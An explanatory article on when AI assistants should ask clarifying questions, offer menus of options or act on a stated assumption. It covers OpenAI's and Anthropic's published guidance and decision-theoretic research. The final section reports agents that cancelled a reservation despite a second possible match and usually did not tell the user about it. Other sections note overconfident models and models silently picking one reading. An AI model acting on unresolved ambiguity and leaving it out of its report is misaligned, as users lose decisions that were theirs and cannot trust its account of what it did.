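# When an AI assistant should offer options instead of acting on its best guess

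## What an assistant can do with an unclear request

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. Most requests leave something out, because people skip what seems obvious to them and what they haven't thought about yet. The assistant can act on its best guess, meaning the reading of the request, or the action, that it expects to serve the user best given what it knows. It can also ask a clarifying question, or present a menu, a set of two or more options for the user to choose from. Misreading a request used to do little harm, because a chatbot would only produce a useless paragraph. It can do more harm now that many assistants are agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or booking travel, and can spend the user's money by mistake.

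Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book me a flight to London on Friday," and the assistant finds three tickets. The cheapest costs $90 and leaves at nine in the evening. The earliest costs $140 and leaves at seven in the morning. The third costs $260, leaves at noon, and is the only one the airline will change or refund. The request doesn't indicate which ticket the user would prefer.

### Five responses to the same request

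The assistant could buy the $90 ticket without asking and report only that the booking is done. This is the best result for a user who wanted the cheapest seat. But a user who has a lunch meeting in London that day may not notice the problem until Thursday night, since a bare confirmation gives them no reason to check.

The assistant could also act on a stated assumption, a guess that it tells the user about so that the user can correct it. It might write, "I took the cheapest, which leaves at 9 p.m.; tell me if you need to be there earlier." The extra sentence takes almost no effort and shows the user which part was a guess. It helps less when the correction comes too late, as it does here because the $90 ticket is non-refundable. The assistant can avoid this by stating the assumption before it pays, but then it has to wait for a reply.

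An assistant can ask a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, and the question can be open or come with listed answers. An open question ("What matters most to you on this flight?") lets the user mention things the assistant had not considered, such as a dislike of one airport. But the user has to guess what the trade-offs are. If the user replies "cheap, but not too late", the assistant still doesn't know whether nine in the evening is too late.

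With a menu, the assistant searches before replying, then shows the three tickets with their times and prices. Picking one is usually less work for the user than answering an open question. But the user will probably choose from the list, so whoever writes it has some influence over the result.

Finally, the assistant can offer a menu of finished versions instead of descriptions. This is often the most useful response for a logo or the opening of a speech, because the user can't judge the result well from a label like "warm but formal". It seems like overkill for a flight, where the assistant would have to fill in three complete bookings, with seats, luggage and the train from the airport, and stop each one at the payment page.

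All of these responses except silent action take some of the user's time and attention, and any that wait for a reply also add delay. An assistant can also combine responses. For example, it can hold the $90 fare, tell the user it has done so, and list the other two underneath.

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a paper about software in which either the person or the program can take the lead. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting in response. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was middling, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut went ahead with the scheduling. Horvitz derived the cut-offs from the benefits and drawbacks of each response. AI developers today publish much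 the same guidance, but without numerical cut-offs.

### Why offer options at all

The most familiar reason to offer options is that the user knows what they want and the assistant doesn't. In this case, offering options is only one way to find out. For a booking, a calendar entry that reads "lunch, London, Friday" would be better than a question, and a long record of past bookings might be too. The answer matters only as much as it improves the final booking. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information.

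Sometimes the user doesn't know what they want either. Many people who type "book me a flight" have no view on refunds yet. Most would say yes if asked in the abstract whether they want flexibility, but they start to form a real preference when they see that a flexible ticket costs $170 more than the cheapest seat. An open question works badly here because the user doesn't have an answer yet, and searching their history may not turn one up. A menu or a set of finished versions gives them something to react to, although the way the assistant writes the menu may influence the preference they form.

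Another reason to offer options is that some decisions belong to the user, even if the assistant could predict them. The user's money and time are at stake. If an assistant could name the ticket a user would pick 99 times out of 100, it would have much less reason to ask out of ignorance, but the user's claim to decide would be just as strong, because it never depended on the assistant's error rate. Similarly, a woman whose husband can predict her vote perfectly still hasn't voted until she fills in the ballot, because even an accurate prediction of her choice can't authorise the vote for her.

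OpenAI now makes this argument in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 revision about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not act as if its forecast of what the user will conclude were the user's decision. OpenAI says it worries that a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own.

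This argument is different from the argument that users should check the assistant's choices in case it is wrong. That argument does weaken as assistants improve, because they make fewer errors.

If the assistant's prediction is right, offering options leads to the same ticket and takes the user thirty seconds longer. For many decisions nobody gains from that, so people delegate them. A user who says "Book whichever you think is best" has still made a decision that was theirs to make. The user's right to decide therefore doesn't require the assistant to offer options every time, only that the user either choose or delegate the choice. But a user who says "Book me a flight" delegates some of the choice without saying how much. Most people would be content for the assistant to pick the seat, though fewer would be content for it to spend an extra $170.

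ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, lets the company's personal agents, called "dots", pay for things with the user's approval. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with something like Face ID before the dot pays. The notes mention no exception for purchases the dot is sure about. This step also guards against fraud, so respect for the user's authority is not its only purpose. Users can still approve a purchase without knowing the alternatives. Someone who approves the $90 ticket on a payment screen may never learn that a seven o'clock flight existed.

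### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The Model Spec contains a guideline headed "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The wording and examples below come from the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025. The main principle is that the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Before asking, it should try to fill the gap from context or from sources such as file searches and the web. When a question would be trivial, it should state an assumption instead and let the user correct it. The assistant should usually "take a stab" at the request and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information available. Where possible, it should ask and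 start work at the same time.

Three of the examples under the guideline mark out where OpenAI draws the line.

- A user asks for help writing a Valentine's Day card to her or his husband. The approved response is a question: sweet, funny or a mix, and are there any memories or qualities to mention? The response that OpenAI marks as a violation is a complete card addressed to "[Husband's Name]", full of warm phrases that would fit any marriage.
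- A user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. Here OpenAI wants the assistant to assume Rochester, New York, list the colleges, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. Stopping to ask "New York or Minnesota?" is the violation.
- A user asks who is on the roster of the Giants. The assistant should ask which team, since the name could mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants in Japan. If its memory shows that the user follows San Francisco, it should simply answer. Giving the San Francisco roster with no such context is the violation.

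The Valentine's card is the clearest of the three cases. Only the user knows the missing details, and without them the card is close to worthless. The other two cases are harder to tell apart than they look. A wrong list of colleges and a wrong list of players do similarly little damage, and the user can spot either mistake at a glance. The difference seems to be how far one reading stands out. Rochester, New York is much the likelier subject of a question about colleges, while at least two of the Giants teams have large followings. That distinction is sensible but one of degree, and OpenAI doesn't say how much likelier the leading reading has to be. Its label for the Giants case also allows a "comprehensive answer", which would presumably cover all three teams without asking the user which one they meant.

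The card example is slightly at odds with the advice to attempt an answer. A generic draft takes seconds and does no harm, so the assistant could write a short one and then ask about the husband. The guideline recommends doing both when feasible. Two or three contrasting openings might work even better. OpenAI's only comment on the example is that a generic card "would not really advance the conversation".

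The right response also depends on the stakes and the setting. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, guessing ibuprofen is a violation, presumably because a wrong answer could hurt someone. The assistant should ask for the pill's name instead. When a developer asks for Python code to be converted to JavaScript, with only valid code in the output, the assistant should not ask where the code will run, because a question would break the format and there may be nobody to answer it. In the approved response, the assistant assumes Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript outside a browser, and states the assumption in a code comment.

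OpenAI's guideline gives limited help with the flight request. OpenAI wants the assistant to announce actions that are logically necessary to fulfil a request, without waiting for approval, and to get confirmation for actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. Buying a ticket is logically necessary to "book me a flight", but buying the $260 ticket or the $90 one in particular is not.

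Another example in the Spec comes closer. A user wants a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and has told the assistant to book everything through a saved account. In the approved response, the assistant still checks with the user before spending anything. It sends a short list of what it is about to do, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, and invites corrections. The user can approve these assumptions all at once rather than pick from a menu, and the assistant may then choose any itinerary that fits. OpenAI wants few interruptions partly because users who keep having to confirm trivial things may start confirming everything out of habit.

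OpenAI has revised the Spec since then. The update of 18 August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the guideline on clarifying questions in that update, though they refer to "a few other small changes". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a much larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the Spec around underlying values, the first of them faithfulness to human intent. The guideline's current wording may therefore differ from the text above. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want.

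Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. By his account, a model facing an ambiguous request should now cover all plausible readings if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. He also noticed that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. On paper, this gives a user who is tired of confirmations more room to tell the model to stop asking.

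### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), whose passages on unclear requests are shorter and less procedural than OpenAI's. Claude is asked to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of the document's examples, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to pick from, so offering only one could be too literal. In another, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content, so adding it would probably be too liberal.

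In the "happy" example, the list of options is itself the answer, and reading "glad, cheerful, content, elated" takes only two seconds. The user is also choosing by how the words sound, and might be unable to say in advance what they wanted. This reasoning needs adjusting for the flight, because three tickets take longer to compare than four words and the assistant still has to buy the one the user picks.

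Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to attend to standards that the user holds but would not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. An open question won't uncover a standard that people wouldn't mention even when asked to spell out their goals, so the assistant has to infer it or show the user a case where it matters. For example, a traveller may never mention that a layover in a particular country would cause a visa problem, but would notice it at once on a list of itineraries.

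A single sentence instructs Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", and the document doesn't define "genuine". The instruction follows a warning against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. The document also discourages needless questions, though less directly. It states that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe", and a needless question is slightly unhelpful.

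Claude must also respect the user's right to make decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". The example given is a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concern, and should then fix the bug the programmer's way. Claude already knows what the programmer wants, so ignorance isn't the reason the decision stays with the user. The flight is surely within the user's purview too, but the programmer example doesn't show what Claude should do when the user hasn't noticed that there is a decision to make.

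### What both leave to judgment

Both companies want the assistant to start from the most plausible reading and to ask questions only about the doubt that remains. They differ mostly in method. OpenAI names the drawbacks to weigh and gives worked examples with right and wrong answers, while Askell and colleagues say they generally favour judgment over strict rules and decision procedures, and list things to attend to. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI gives its advice on clarifying questions the weakest level of authority in the Spec, where context alone can override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such defaults as the assistant's "best guess" behaviour when nobody has stated a preference, and says that its rubrics for grey areas are not meant to be a single mechanical rule.

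These are also statements of intent, and the models don't always follow them. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution. OpenAI measured the gap with Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers the whole document. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Newer models have since replaced these, and an overall rate may not reflect how well a model handles clarifying questions.

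Neither the guideline nor the constitution's passages on helpfulness specify how much the user's time is worth or how likely the leading reading must be before the assistant should just act. They also give little help in deciding which tickets to offer, how many, and in what order. Better models will close some of this gap, since they will be better at working out that this user wants the early flight on this Friday. But as OpenAI argues, intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make where values are at stake. Whether an assistant may spend $170 of a user's money on flexibility without asking is at least partly a question of values.

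## Calculating whether to act, ask or offer options

OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, but it doesn't explain how. Decision theory has a method for this, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer described in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard developed in a 1966 paper on information value theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI assistants that can either ask the user something or commit to an action. Under this method, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does and the expected improvement outweighs the inconvenience of asking.

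### The rule, worked through for the flight

The assistant starts with its beliefs, a probability b(θ) for each thing θ the user might want. For the flight to London, it might assign 0.6 to the cheapest ticket, 0.3 to the earliest and 0.1 to the flexible one.

It also needs a utility, U(θ, a), which is a number for how good action a would be for a user who wants θ. Let the right ticket be worth 100 and a wrong non-refundable ticket −100. A wrong flexible ticket gets 0, because the user can return it and be roughly where they started. The expected utility of buying a particular ticket is the average of these numbers, weighted by the beliefs:

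EU(a) = Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

| Ticket the assistant buys | User wants cheapest (0.6) | User wants earliest (0.3) | User wants flexible (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, $90 | 100 | −100 | −100 | 20 |
| Earliest, $140 | −100 | 100 | −100 | −40 |
| Flexible, $260 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The value of acting now, V(b), is the highest number in the last column. Here it is 20, from buying the cheapest ticket. That is much less than the 100 the right ticket is worth, because there is a 40% chance of buying the wrong one.

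Now suppose the assistant asks a question q first. For each possible answer y, it would update its beliefs to b_y and choose the best action under the new beliefs. The expected value after asking is the average over the answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

V_post(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y)

The value of information is the improvement, V_post(q) − V(b). If the assistant offers a menu of all three tickets, it buys whichever one the user picks, and the result is worth 100. Acting without asking is worth 20, so the value of information is 100 − 20 = 80. If the effort of reading the menu and choosing reduces the value by 10, offering the menu is still worth 90, which is more than 20, so the assistant should offer it.

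Most questions give the assistant less information than this. Suppose it asks, "Do you need to be in London by lunchtime?" and only users who want the earliest ticket would say yes. The chance of a yes is 0.3, and the assistant then buys the right ticket, for a utility of 100. After a no, the cheapest ticket is right with probability 6/7, and buying it has an expected utility of about 71. The weighted average is 80, so the question's value of information is 60. Offering the menu would still be better, even if answering the question took the user no effort.

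Under the full rule, the assistant works out the value of information for each candidate question, subtracts the burden of asking it, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise it acts. After each answer, it repeats the calculation with updated probabilities.

Acting can be better than offering a menu when mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose instead that the user notices every wrong booking and can swap the ticket, losing 15 in fees and bother. Buying the cheapest ticket then yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 85 = 94, while the menu still yields 90. The menu takes 10 from every user's result, whereas only 40% of users need a swap, so the average loss from swaps is 6. The advantage of acting disappears if users miss more than about one wrong booking in twenty.

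### Why a confidence threshold can't do the same job

A fixed confidence threshold is a simpler rule, but it ignores whether a mistake can be undone. Under such a rule, the assistant acts when its confidence in its best guess exceeds, say, 80%, and asks otherwise. The assistant is 60% confident in the cheapest ticket whether or not the user can swap it, so a threshold above 60% makes it ask in both situations, and a threshold below 60% makes it act in both. No fixed threshold makes it offer the menu when the ticket can't be swapped and book immediately when it can.

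If a menu would reveal what the user wants, the assistant should act without showing it when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from being wrong, is less than the loss from showing the menu. When the booking is final, a mistake turns 100 into −100, a loss of 200. Showing the menu reduces the value by 10, so the assistant should act only if its chance of error is under 5%, which makes the threshold for acting 95% confidence. When the user can swap the ticket, a mistake loses 15 and the threshold falls to about 33%. Horvitz used this kind of reasoning to set the cut-offs for LookOut, and different stakes would have led to different cut-offs.

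Dong and colleagues give two examples with language models in which each question deducted 0.05 points. One agent stopped asking once its confidence reached 90%, while another calculated the value of information. In a medical diagnosis worth 10 points, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent asked thirteen questions and correctly chose constipation. In an animal-guessing game worth one point, the value-of-information agent stopped at the eighth question and correctly guessed an alpaca, with only 55% confidence. The threshold agent reached the same answer at question 17.

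A threshold for asking that works well on one task can work badly on another, even with the same model. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate how incomplete a request was from 0 to 1 and ask for clarification if the rating reached a threshold. He removed details from half the requests and measured how well the agents spotted the incomplete requests using F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Of the thresholds tested, 0.75 gave DeepSeek-v3.2-exp its highest score on household tasks (0.88) and its lowest on online shopping (0.19). No single threshold was best across the five models and two tasks.

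### How a language model estimates the inputs

In the flight example, the probabilities and utilities were given. A real assistant has to produce them, and Dong and colleagues get most of them by prompting the language model itself.

To estimate its beliefs, the model reads the conversation and any history, then writes a probability for each possibility. In the flight task, it estimates the probabilities that the user prefers a lower price, prefers a higher one or doesn't care, which must sum to 1. This format seems to help somewhat. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier research in which the format made stated probabilities more accurate on several tasks with a fixed set of answers, but less accurate on a set of olympiad problems.

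The model also proposes a handful of candidate questions. For each possible user goal, such as getting the cheapest ticket, it predicts how a user with that goal would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probability it assigns to each goal gives the probability of each answer. The model then adds the question and a predicted answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities of the goals again. V_post can be calculated from these estimates, plus the utilities and the penalty for asking, which the researchers supply.

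The sum in V_post requires a finite list of answers. An open question such as "What matters most to you on this flight?" has countless possible replies, so Dong and colleagues allow only yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Each question is therefore a menu, though its options describe the user's preferences rather than particular tickets. They adopted the restriction to keep the computation manageable, so it isn't evidence that closed questions serve people better. The simulation probably undervalues open questions, because it can't include a reply that raises a possibility the assistant hasn't already thought of.

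The calculation also looks only one step ahead, comparing "act now" with "ask one question, then act", so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the only choice is between the cheapest and earliest tickets, and the user needs the earliest one only if lunch is in central London and starts before one o'clock. The assistant gives each condition an independent 50% chance. Asking about either condition alone has a value of zero, because even after a yes the cheapest ticket is still as good a choice as the earliest. Asking about both is worth 50, but an assistant that looks only one step ahead would ask neither question.

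### How well the calculation works in practice

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In one, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100 using yes/no questions. In another, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, with answers drawn from real conversations between doctors and patients. In a third, it saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. For the fourth, a shopping task, the researchers removed details from requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium", for example, became "buy a t-shirt".

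The researchers compared the method with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. By their count, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had hand-tuned the alternatives for each condition and hadn't tuned the agent.

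The most prominent result combines the two guessing games, using GPT-4.1 with a penalty of 0.01 per question. The value-of-information agent scored 14.14, and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. The published figures are consistent with a score that adds ten animal games to one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. The value-of-information agent won by asking more questions, about 12 per animal compared with the threshold agent's 8.5, and it identified 76% of the animals compared with 59%.

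That comparison leaves out a simpler agent that always asked the maximum number of questions. It scored slightly higher, at 14.40, which makes sense because the penalty for asking was almost zero. When the penalty rose to 0.05, its score fell to 6.00, while the value-of-information agent scored 9.07. The value-of-information method's main advantage is that it adjusts to the penalty without retuning. It also did this in the flight task, where the agent asked 1.5 questions on average and predicted choices about as well as one that always asked four.

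The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. The tables also contain a few narrow losses elsewhere, so the count of 18 presumably includes near-ties as matches.

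### Value of information is different from information gain

Many earlier systems chose questions by information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty. Unlike the value of information, information gain ignores whether the uncertainty matters for the decision. Suppose the assistant could ask whether the user is visiting family or friends in London, and thinks each is equally likely. The answer would provide one bit of information, while the lunchtime question would provide about 0.88 bits, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask about family or friends. But if the answer doesn't affect which ticket to buy, its value of information is 0, compared with 60 for the lunchtime question.

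*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this difference matters. The paper's system, REVOIR, keeps a short, weighted list of things the user might mean and revises it after each message. It also simulates what would happen if it acted and the user then corrected it, so it can compare asking now with acting and fixing any mistake later. Dong and colleagues' method doesn't make this comparison. The researchers also built REIGN, which is the same as REVOIR except that it seeks information gain.

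The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several valid interpretations. A simulated user had one interpretation in mind, and another language model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. When the assistant had only one chance to answer, REVOIR running on Llama-3.1-8B reached its best score, 0.553, after an average of 5.6 questions. REIGN asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a system that asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold came close to REVOIR's score, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

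These gains are modest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 without asking anything and 0.619 when given the correct answer to rephrase, so the clarification methods had room to improve the score by about 0.12. One method, which generated 20 candidate responses and took a vote on whether to ask, scored 0.564. It beat REVOIR but used more than three times as much computation.

The clearest support for the value-of-information approach came when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With the largest allowance for long messages, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 and relied on corrections for the rest, while REIGN asked about as many as before. REVOIR's change matches the flight example, where acting first is better if a mistake is easy to correct. Counting both questions and corrections, REVOIR interrupted the user less than before at every setting except the one with the tightest limit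 on message length.

The second test, ADAPT, was a simulated kitchen where the agent prepared meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR, with some example users in its prompt, satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions on this task satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked.

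General reasoning ability didn't produce the same behaviour. When GPT-5.4-mini could reason for longer, it usually asked fewer questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to one interpretation of the question.

With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, apparently because they tended to cover several interpretations at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, it listed five actors from five productions. The grader didn't penalise length, which favoured this approach. Still, a list of five actors takes a few seconds to read and saves the user from answering a question. When the possibilities are that quick to read, the calculation would also support listing them, as Claude's constitution suggests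 for "a word that means happy".

All these users were simulated, and real people may be easier to satisfy. Human volunteers who judged some of the same final answers agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 it had accepted, but on only eight of the 18 it had rejected.

### When the assistant's beliefs are wrong

The calculation relies on calibrated beliefs, meaning that readings the assistant rates at 60% should turn out to be right about 60% of the time. Some error is harmless. When the ticket is non-refundable, the menu is the right choice at any confidence below 95%, so an assistant that is 85% confident when it should be 60% will still offer the menu. If the same assistant were 96% confident, it would buy the ticket, expecting a result worth 92 but getting one worth 20 on average.

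Language models can be overconfident by that much. Matsnev found that agents running on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five of his benchmarks, where the average gap between stated confidence and success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. The agents were rating their confidence that an action would succeed, which depends on more than understanding the request, so he also asked them to rate separately how incomplete the request was. On household tasks, this raised the F1 score for spotting incomplete requests by 73% over a single confidence rating, averaged across five models. It helped much less in some cases. On the shopping task, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only about a tenth of the incomplete requests.

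A model's confidence estimates can be improved. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, found that the probabilities a model assigns internally to its possible answers were better calibrated than the confidence stated in its written output. They also found patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones. Fine-tuning that concentrated changes along those patterns improved calibration with little effect on accuracy. Their tests used question-answering benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much this would help with an ambiguous booking request.

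Another approach is to correct the model's stated numbers and give them back to it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) starts with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can open boxes to check them, but each check shrinks the prize, so the best point to stop depends on how much it shrinks. The small model Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and in 94% with them. Some of that improvement is expected, because the model can't work out the best strategy without knowing the probabilities. But it also needed to reason about them, since it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games when it was given the probabilities with its reasoning mode turned off.

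Ding and colleagues then had the model decide whether to look something up before answering a factual question. Its stated confidence was off by 0.618 on average. They reduced this error to 0.029 by comparing its past confidence with its accuracy on other questions and adjusting the new figures to match. But the model's average reward, after a penalty for lookups, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a programming task, supplying probabilities during reinforcement learning raised the reward from 0.259 to 0.268. The model's behaviour changed more than its reward did. Without the probabilities, the trained model always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, however large the penalty for testing, whereas with them it took the penalty into account.

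None of these tasks involved asking a user anything, but the same correction could work for an assistant's beliefs about what a user wants. The assistant would need a record of how often the guesses it gave a 60% chance were right. Menus could supply this record, because each choice is evidence about which guess was right, as long as the menu didn't push the user towards a particular option.

### Readings the model never considered

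Corrections of this kind don't help when the assistant's list leaves out the reading the user intended. If the assistant considers only the cheapest ticket, its belief in that ticket is 1 and the value of information is 0 for every question, so it buys the ticket without asking, even if the user wanted a different one.

Saparina and Lapata (2025) say in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that language models commonly respond to ambiguous requests by committing to a single reading. They trained models to list the alternatives instead, rewarding them for covering more of the valid answers when a request was ambiguous and for not inventing alternatives when it was clear. The trained models covered more valid answers than the baselines did.

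Models often leave out interpretations of a question that they could have answered. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) examines models that turn ordinary questions into database queries. When a model left out a valid interpretation, it could still answer it 49–66% of the time if the researchers explicitly asked it to. Even when a model could answer every interpretation of an ambiguous question correctly, it reported all of them only 12–28% of the time. This suggests that an assistant should list the possible interpretations as a separate step before it assigns probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build such a step into REVOIR by prompting the model for five distinct interpretations.

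A menu can also include a "none of these" option in case the assistant has missed what the user wants. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user meant London, Ontario, and that such a user would pick one of the three tickets anyway because the menu doesn't mention the city. The menu's expected value then falls from 90 to 50. If the user can choose "none of these" and does, the assistant gets another chance to find the right flight.

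### Utilities that nobody can state

Few users could say whether a missed lunch is worth −100 or −40 points to them, or how many points to deduct for having to read a menu. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the numbers.

For the flight, though, rough numbers are enough. If a wrong booking can't be changed, offering the menu is better at any menu cost below 80. If the user will notice a wrong ticket and can swap it for 15, acting is better at any menu cost above 6. An assistant that estimates the menu cost at 10 when it is really 30 will still choose correctly in both cases. It matters much more whether the ticket is refundable, which the assistant can look up. Precise numbers matter mainly when the options are nearly equal, and then choosing the worse one does little harm.

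The burden a question places on the user is probably the hardest input to estimate. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, though a fifth question in a row is surely more annoying than the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set a limit on how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and the penalty grows as they exceed it. Most people would find setting a limit easier than assigning points, although a short question can still be hard to answer.

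*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of an unknown fact without using probabilities, as the worst loss that the safest plan could suffer without that fact. This is more cautious than averaging. For the flight, it favours the menu even when the loss from a swap is only 15, because a swap is the worst case and the loss from showing the menu is 10.

Even with better numbers, the formula would have two problems. It assumes the user already has a preference, which someone who has never thought about refunds doesn't. It also gives no weight to the user's right to decide, so an assistant following it at 99% confidence would buy even a non-refundable ticket without asking. A developer who thinks people should approve their own purchases has to add that as a separate rule, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT Wallet.

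### Users who answer wrongly

The flight calculation assumed that the user picks the right ticket from the menu, but people sometimes misread options, choose in a hurry or don't know the answer. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) prove when asking is still worthwhile for a choice between two possibilities. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, asking is better than not asking when the loss from the question itself plus the rate of wrong answers is less than the error rate without asking.

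The same arithmetic works for the flight. Offering a menu subtracts 10 points, which is 5% of the 200-point difference between a right booking and a wrong one. Without asking, the assistant books the wrong flight 40% of the time, so the menu is worth offering if up to 35% of users pick the wrong ticket. That limit falls quickly as the assistant's guesses improve. If its best guess were right 90% of the time, the menu would stop being worthwhile once more than 5% of users picked wrongly.

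Users can't answer some of the questions an assistant might ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, gives the example of asking for the internal state of a cache manager. The answer might be very useful to the assistant, but a typical user wouldn't know it. A model that simulates replies will overvalue such a question if its simulated user knows more than the real one.

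Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem. Their simulated user dismissed 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR hadn't been set up to expect. With only one chance to answer, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods tested. It also continued to perform well when the user dismissed most questions, while agents that relied on ordinary prompting got worse.

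When a user brushes off a question, the assistant at least knows that it has learned nothing. A wrong answer is more dangerous because it looks like a right one. If the user taps the $90 ticket without noticing the 9 p.m. departure, an assistant that treats the choice as certain will see no value in asking another question and will buy the ticket.

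## Acting first and making the guess easy to correct

If an assistant acts on a stated assumption and guesses right, the user gets the result without having to choose. A wrong guess serves the user well only if they notice the mistake and can easily undo it.

The flight calculation assumed that the user notices every wrong booking and can swap the ticket for a loss of 15. This made acting worth 94, compared with 90 for the menu. Now suppose the user notices only half of the wrong bookings. A wrong booking is still worth 85 if the user catches it but −100 if they miss it, so the average is 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × (−100) = −7.5. Buying the cheapest ticket is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−7.5) = 57, much less than the menu. Even if the assistant's guess were right 90% of the time, acting would be worth only about 89.

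An undo button helps little if the assistant's guess is hard to spot in the output. Making swaps free would raise the value of acting only from 57 to 60, because users who don't notice a mistake never ask for a swap. Making sure that every user noticed would raise it to 94, even with the fee.

Some agents act more readily when they can undo the action, but often don't tell the user what they assumed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", where a search displayed one matching reservation but reported a total of two. By the researchers' standard, an agent may cancel only if it has seen that just one reservation fits, the user has resolved the doubt, or it tells the user about the doubt while they can still reverse the cancellation. When 13 agents were given a tool for reversing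 the action, those that had previously held back acted more often. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted mentioned the second match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. This test didn't include the newest Claude and GPT models.

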